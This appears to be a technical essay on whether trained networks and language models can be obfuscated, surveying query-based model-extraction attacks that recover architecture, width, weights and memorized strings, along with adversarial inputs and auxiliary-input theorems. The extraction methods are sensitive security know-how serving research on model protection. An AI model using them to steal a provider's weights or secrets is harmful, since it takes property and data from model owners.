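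The outputs of an ordinary network often reveal how its owner built it. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered the number and width of the layers in small networks by querying them. In one of their methods, the attacker guesses a layer's width and tries to reconstruct the next layer's weights. If the guess is three neurons too large, the reconstructed weights end in exactly three zeros. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did the same for small convolutional networks, which scan an image with a small grid of weights. The positions of the nonzero weights showed the size of the grid and how far it moved at each step.

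Large language models reveal some of this too. Their last layer multiplies a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width, by a matrix to give a score for every possible token. The lists of scores span at most $d$ dimensions however many prompts the user tries, so the user can find $d$ by counting the dimensions. The providers of most commercial models have since restricted the features that made this easy. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the width using only the probability of each token the model generated. Across 32 open models the average error was 23%, and 4 of the estimates were exactly right. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters.

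These leaks come from queries, so VBB security allows them. Ellis and colleagues also estimated depth and parameter count from response times, with an average error of about 53% for models with more than 3 billion parameters. Response time depends on the running code, so an obfuscated copy would have its own timing, which need not reveal the original's.

#### Exact weights

The exact weights are also a property of the code. A ReLU network computes the same function if you double a neuron's incoming weights and constant and halve its outgoing weights, or if you reorder the neurons in a layer. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats weights as recovered even if they differ from the originals in these ways.

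Apart from such changes, the function may determine the weights. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1994 proof by Charles Fefferman that the outputs of a network with sigmoid neurons determine its architecture and weights, up to trivial equivalences. Fefferman compared sigmoid networks only with each other, while an obfuscator can produce any circuit, so his result is consistent with the point about architecture. Still, in a suitable class of networks, the weights can be a property of the function, as the source code is in the 2001 family.

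The known methods for recovering weights from an arbitrary program only run it on chosen inputs, so they work equally well with query access. An impossibility proof would need a method that depends on having the code, as the 2001 attack does.

For language models, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that queries can reveal the last matrix, but only up to a change of basis. The matrix $W$ and its input vector $h$ give the same scores as $WA$ and $A^{-1}h$ for any invertible matrix $A$. Modern models usually fix the length of $h$, which limits $A$ to a rotation.

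#### Membership in the training data

Even a network's exact weights may not determine whether a particular document was in its training data. With some training methods, an example that the network already classifies confidently causes no update, so replacing it with another such example leaves every weight the same.

A model's code or outputs can still provide evidence that a document was in its training data. A model that is unusually confident about a document may have trained on it, and anyone who has the document can measure that confidence through queries if the interface returns probabilities. The weights may contain further evidence, but nobody seems to have shown that such evidence survives in every equivalent program. Without such a proof, training-data membership can't be used to show that every obfuscator fails.

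#### A memorized string

A memorized string is a property of the function, since every equivalent program produces it in response to the same prompt. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) defines protected text as extracted when the model generates it on some input. Whether an attacker can find the text through queries depends on how easily they can guess a prompt that produces it. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that saves queries by training a local model on the target's answers and then searching that model for secrets, but the attack still needs a suitable opening text.

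If the only prompt that produces the string is a random 128-bit serial number, queries almost certainly won't find the string, so this case meets the second condition of the test, which a guessable prompt fails. But it appears to fail the first condition, because the string is then like the message in a digital locker. Cryptographers can obfuscate digital lockers under suitable assumptions, so there is no reason to expect an efficient method of finding the string in every equivalent program.

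#### The location of adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change that makes the network give a wrong answer, such as a slightly altered picture of a cat that a classifier labels "dog". The function a network computes determines which inputs are adversarial, and an obfuscator must preserve that function, so it cannot remove them.

Someone who can read a network's weights usually finds adversarial examples by computing how the scores change as each pixel changes. Someone who can only query the network can estimate the same changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so 3,073 queries are enough to measure the effect of changing each number slightly, if the network returns precise scores. Repeating this for 100 steps takes about 300,000 queries, which is efficient in the theorem's sense. If the network returns only labels, an attacker can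 search for the boundary between two labels instead.

Adversarial inputs for ordinary classifiers tend to fail the second condition. Some networks may have errors that only a rare trigger sets off, which queries wouldn't find. But finding such a trigger in obfuscated code can be as hard as finding a password there.

### Networks that queries give away

Networks that someone can reconstruct from queries are at the opposite extreme from the 2001 family, since they leave an obfuscator nothing to protect. Cryptographers have made rapid progress on reconstructing small networks, using methods adapted from attacks on ciphers.

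The basic attack uses the fact that a ReLU network's output follows straight lines except where a neuron switches on or off. Take the network

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2 - 1).$$

Its only neuron switches at the point $(1, 2)$, among others, since $3 - 2 - 1 = 0$. The attacker doesn't know the weights, but can find such a point by moving along a line and looking for a bend. At the bend, the attacker takes a small step $\varepsilon$ forwards and backwards in a direction $\Delta$ and computes

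$$\frac{f(x + \varepsilon\Delta) + f(x - \varepsilon\Delta) - 2f(x)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is 0 where the function is straight. At $(1, 2)$ it is 6 when only $x_1$ changes and 2 when only $x_2$ changes, so the absolute values of the weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. Changing both inputs together gives 4. Weights with the same sign would give $6 + 2 = 8$, so the signs are opposite. The attacker then knows the weights are proportional to either $(3, -1)$ or $(-3, 1)$.

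To choose between these, the attacker must find out which side of the bend the neuron is active on. That is easy here, but in a deep network later layers can obscure it. The first general method, which Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov published in 2020, tried every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has about $10^{77}$. Once the attacker knows a layer completely, they can calculate its outputs and attack the next layer in the same way.

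Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network with 100,000 parameters in less than an hour, using about 3 million queries. In 2024, other researchers developed a polynomial-time method for finding the signs of the weights and reported success on a network with 1.2 million parameters. The method relies on an earlier step to recover the weights apart from their signs, and that step failed in practice beyond the third layer. Liu and colleagues (2025) made that step work in deeper layers and carried out the first complete polynomial-time attack on networks with eight hidden layers, although each layer had only eight neurons. With 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

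Other attacks need only the final label, such as "dog", and no scores. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, used such an attack to recover the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits. They also cut the time to group 2,000 measurements by neuron from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. The table gives the scale of some of these attacks.

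| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker recovers | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | exact scores | eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | about 930 million | within 0.04% on about three quarters of inputs |
| Shen and colleagues | exact scores, but not the architecture | two hidden layers of 64 neurons | 8 to 14 million | outputs within about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
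| Chen and colleagues (2026) | labels only | convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | about 2.1 billion | weights within about $10^{-11}$ |

The first row shows why the number of recovered weights can be misleading. Liu and colleagues recovered 99.9% of the weights that affect the output, but the weights they missed mattered on about a quarter of inputs.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, were the first to extract complete trained networks with several hidden layers from labels alone. Their networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of test inputs, which were random noise rather than images.

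Defences haven't held up well. One method, TraintoDefend, trains the neurons in a layer to have similar weights, so that an attacker confuses them. In November 2026 Wu and colleagues found that existing attacks had failed mainly because they compared only some of the weights and so grouped measurements from different neurons. When Wu and colleagues compared all the available weights, recovery of the first layer rose from 0% to 100% on six small networks. They also report that an earlier attack overcame another defence, rounding the outputs, by taking larger steps.

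### How far this is from a large language model

Researchers have begun to extend these attacks to the components of language models. Transformers often use activation functions without sharp bends, such as GELU and SiLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) shows that this smoothness doesn't protect the weights, because the functions are almost straight outside a narrow region. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies, in a simplified setting, how to recover the weights of attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens.

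Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked one block inside small image transformers. With 8,193 queries they recovered the approximate directions of the block's first-layer weights, and they used more queries to fit the rest of the block. When they replaced the original block with their copy, the model gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images. But they could send any numbers directly into the block and read its raw output, and an ordinary interface doesn't allow either.

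Users of a language model submit tokens, so they can't change an input by a tiny amount and look for a bend in the output. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks also typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks, and don't apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it studies. A 16-bit number has only about three significant digits, so rounding can erase the small differences that the attacks measure.

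A language model with 8 billion parameters is also 80,000 times as large as the network from 2020. Shen and colleagues used up to about 250 queries per parameter on their largest network, and at that rate recovering the language model would take 2 trillion queries. This estimate is optimistic, because Liu and colleagues' attack on an eight-layer network took about 37,000 queries per parameter. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) judged complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, and the attacks published up to November 2026 don't change that.

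These experiments don't contradict the earlier result that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every constant-depth ReLU network. The attacks work on networks that ordinary training tends to yield, and they produce only approximate copies.

Large trained models therefore lie between the two cases that theorems cover, and no theorem published up to November 2026 appears to place them in either. To prove that no obfuscator can protect them, someone would have to find a secret in ordinary models that meets both conditions of the test. An efficient way to learn them exactly from queries would make obfuscation possible but pointless. The best case for a model's owner is that these models, like password checkers, are hard to learn but possible to obfuscate.

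## Does the result about outside information reach trained networks?

The result might apply to trained networks, but only if some of a model's outputs look random to everyone who lacks the weights, and the text that people read probably doesn't. The theorems on auxiliary input cover attackers who have information besides the obfuscated program, and they apply to every class of functions with high enough pseudo-entropy. No published work appears to have checked this condition for trained networks, so the argument here is deduced from the definition and supported by measurements that researchers made for other purposes.

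### What an attacker already has

Someone who obtains an obfuscated model will usually know a good deal about it already, because developers publish related models. The *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026) covers a Pro and a Flash model, gives the equations of their attention layers and links to working code. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four public models, including two that DeepSeek made by distilling its R1 model into Qwen and Llama models. The OLMo models come with their training text and with snapshots saved during training, and *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) used both.

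Suppose a company publishes a base model, fine-tunes it for legal work, and sells the result in obfuscated form. The base model is independent auxiliary input if the company fixed it before making the random choices used in fine-tuning. A public 4-bit copy of the legal model would be dependent auxiliary input, because it is computed from the weights that the obfuscator is meant to hide.

The simulator also receives the 4-bit copy, so the definition doesn't count anything the copy reveals by itself as a leak. If the copy reveals roughly 4 of the 16 bits in each weight, the obfuscator still has about 12 to protect. The obfuscated program must not reveal anything more to someone who studies it alongside the copy. An owner would want this guarantee, which the 2001 definition doesn't provide.

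### What the condition asks of a model

A single fixed network has no entropy, because nothing about it is random. The natural class to consider is all the models that the same training procedure could have produced with other random seeds and data samples.

For this class, there must be some set of inputs on which random values could replace a model's outputs without any efficient observer noticing. These values may follow a distribution tailored to that model, so they can keep everything predictable about its outputs and vary only the rest. But they must contain slightly more bits of randomness than there are bits in the obfuscated program.

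A model's outputs can't really contain that much randomness, because weights of $B$ bits allow at most $2^B$ different lists of outputs. Memorized random strings don't raise this limit, because the weights have to store them. An obfuscated program will normally be at least as long as the weights, so the outputs have to look more random than they are.

Pseudorandom functions produce output that looks random to observers with limited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that other deterministic computations can too. The question is whether a trained network is one of them.

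### How many outputs would be needed

Take a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, or $1.28 \times 10^{11}$ bits, and a width of 4,096, which is typical at this size. Because the model's last matrix is the same at every position in a text, the scores at one position add at most 4,096 numbers' worth of information. If each number has 16 bits, that is 65,536 bits per position, and

$$\frac{1.28 \times 10^{11}}{65{,}536} \approx 1.95 \text{ million}$$

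positions are enough to match the length of the weights. About 2,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each contain that many. If obfuscation makes the program a thousand times as long, the number rises to 1.95 billion positions.

This assumes that every bit looks random, when far fewer do. If only the last bit of each number looks random, an obfuscated program as long as the weights requires about 31 million positions. But the definition allows any polynomial number of inputs, so even a little apparent randomness per output would be enough if it kept adding up.

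The condition therefore depends on whether the outputs eventually become predictable. If an efficient observer can learn the model so well that further outputs add almost nothing new, the total levels off and the condition fails. If every new output contains something nobody could predict from the others, the total eventually exceeds the length of any obfuscated program.

### Evidence that outputs are predictable

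The best evidence against the condition comes from models' scores. Golowich, Liu and Shetty arranged these scores in large tables, with a row for each opening text and columns for possible continuations. In every model they tried, a table of much lower rank was close to the real one, so combinations of a few rows could approximate all the others. They could also generate a sensible continuation of a prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

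This lets an observer detect replaced outputs. If random values replaced the scores for one prompt, the new values would not fit the combination that predicts that prompt's scores from other prompts. The large-scale pattern of the scores therefore can't supply the apparent randomness.

But the approximation improves very slowly. A second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), reports a measured average error that falls roughly as $1/d^{0.1}$, where $d$ is the rank of the approximation. If that trend continues, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. The tables therefore show that the leading digits are predictable, but give little evidence about the last ones.

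The same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that uses queries to learn a close approximation of any model whose error falls fast enough. The theorem requires the error to fall as a large power of $d$, and the measured exponent of 0.1 is too small. In a demonstration, a simplified version of the algorithm learned a small story-writing model well enough to produce readable but odd sentences.

Language models can also compress text very well. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports 0.85 bits per byte for Wikipedia text with a transformer, compared with 2.58 with the standard program gzip. This is only limited evidence that what the models write contains little randomness, because the total number of bits still grows with the amount of text. At 0.85 bits per byte, 150 billion bytes of text contain about as many bits as the 8-billion-parameter model's weights.

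Those figures also concern human writing, and much of its unpredictability comes from the people who wrote it. Someone who has a deterministic model's weights can predict its answers exactly. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) explains that a compressor of this kind uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which its model gave probability $p$, and that decompression requires the identical model. A simulator doesn't have that model, so it can at best train an imitation from queries, and it needs extra bits for every answer the imitation fails to predict.

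Suppose distillation produces an imitation that gives 99% probability to every token the original chooses. Each token then takes about 0.0145 bits to encode, and the total reaches the length of the weights after roughly 9 trillion tokens. A successful distillation therefore doesn't refute the condition unless the imitation keeps improving fast enough for the total to level off. The remaining errors don't prove that the condition holds either, because a better imitation might predict them.

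Finzi and colleagues separate what a learner absorbs from data, measured by the fall in its prediction error, from the error that remains at the end of training. One could apply their method by training increasingly capable imitators on a model's exact outputs and checking whether the remaining error approaches zero. If the total error stayed below the length of the obfuscated program, that would refute the condition. A remaining error that levelled off above zero would support it, but only for the learners tested.

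### The last digits of exact outputs

In an ordinary model, the last digits of the scores are the most likely place to find apparent randomness. But on most systems those digits are not a fixed function of the input, so an obfuscator cannot preserve them.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token. The 1,000 answers included 80 different ones. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

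The differences come from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds. When Thinking Machines fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

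In a separate speed test, its first version took about twice as long as the usual software. *DeepSeek-V4* reports the same consistency with minimal loss of speed.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) showed that even without special software, outputs were normally identical bit for bit when the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests were the same. He also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts every bit of the results from several kinds of Nvidia chips. An ordinary circuit can therefore reproduce the last digits of those results, and an obfuscator could in principle preserve them.

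These digits may well look random to someone without the weights. Each depends on a long chain of roundings, and Cankaya's program needed the weights and the exact rounding rules of each chip to reproduce them. But the condition requires the digits to look random to every efficient test, and nobody designed rounding to do that. The attacks that reconstruct small networks from queries use very precise outputs, so fine digits can contain usable information about the weights. If someone recovered a model exactly, all its digits would become predictable. Nobody has based the digits' unpredictability on a hard mathematical problem, as cryptographers do for pseudorandom functions.

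### If only rounded outputs or chosen tokens matter

An owner has little reason to preserve the last digits of a model's scores. Yuan and colleagues found that changing the type or number of chips, or the number of simultaneous requests, often changes a model's answers, and companies use the models anyway. The owner could instead have the obfuscator exactly preserve a function that outputs rounded scores, or only the chosen token.

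This reduces the apparent randomness but may not remove it. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. On another system it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have" instead. When two tokens are this close, the choice depends on digits that rounding would have hidden. Small differences can also change a rounded score when the original score lies near the boundary between two rounded values.

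Suppose that one token in a hundred is such a close call and that each close call looks like a coin toss. Each token then gives 0.01 bits on average, so 12.8 trillion tokens would match the length of the weights. The definition permits even that many tokens. It is unknown whether close calls look like coin tosses. An observer might be able to predict them by asking the same question in slightly different words.

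Allowing the obfuscated program to make mistakes helps the owner more. In the witness-encryption proof, the obfuscated program is the solution to the puzzle of finding a short program that produces a given list of outputs. If it may be wrong on up to 1% of a list of yes-or-no answers, other short programs that are wrong on up to 1% must also count as solutions. Each program then matches many more lists, and each answer needs an extra 0.081 bits of apparent randomness to compensate. Answers that look like coin tosses supply 1 bit each, which is plenty. But if only one answer in a hundred is a close call, the answers supply just 0.01 bits each on average, and this proof no longer works.

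Some owners could accept an obfuscated model that preserves the meaning of each answer but not its exact wording. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that requiring exact reproduction of chatbot text is unnecessarily strict, because different wording can be equally useful. A model that preserved only meaning wouldn't solve a puzzle about exact wording. A puzzle about meaning would need the content of the answers to look random, but content is the most predictable part of a model's answers.

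### Models that contain a secret key

The condition holds for some networks. The outputs of a network built to compute a secure cipher with a secret key look random, and the relevant class contains one such network for each possible key. A language model that has only learned how to carry out a cipher doesn't meet the condition, because the user has to supply the key in the prompt. Anyone can then compute the correct output and tell it from a random one.

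A less obvious case is a chatbot that samples its answers. An obfuscated circuit can't generate random bits, so either the user supplies them or the program computes pseudorandom ones. Suppose the program computes them by applying a pseudorandom function with a secret key to the prompt. Goldwasser and Kalai proved that signature schemes that get their randomness this way, from the message being signed, have super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. Their proof relies on the randomness in each signature and not on how hard signatures are to forge, so it should also apply to the chatbot.

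On this reasoning, an observer couldn't tell the chatbot's answers from answers sampled with real coin tosses. If no single story has a probability above $2^{-100}$, each story contributes at least 100 bits, so about 1.3 billion different requests for stories yield at least as many bits as the weights contain. The chosen words are enough for this, so the last digits aren't needed. An owner can avoid this by letting users supply the random bits, but this gives them more control over what they sample.

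### What would follow if the condition held

If a class of models met the condition and witness encryption exists, no obfuscator could give that class VBB security against every auxiliary input. The auxiliary input could be an encrypted message that anyone with the obfuscated model can decrypt, but someone who can only query the model cannot.

The proof by Bitansky and colleagues still works if the person who prepares the message has only query access. In principle, any customer of a hosted model could therefore write, without the owner's help, a message that only people with a copy of the model could open.

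As with ciphers, the attacks reveal only what the maker of the auxiliary input already knew or could compute from queries, so they don't show that the weights leak.

The auxiliary input in the theorems is also very different from what developers publish. A base model or a 4-bit copy doesn't contain a message locked to the obfuscated program. Such releases may make the condition harder to meet, because they help an observer predict the model's outputs. The theorems therefore don't show whether an obfuscated model would be safe alongside these releases.
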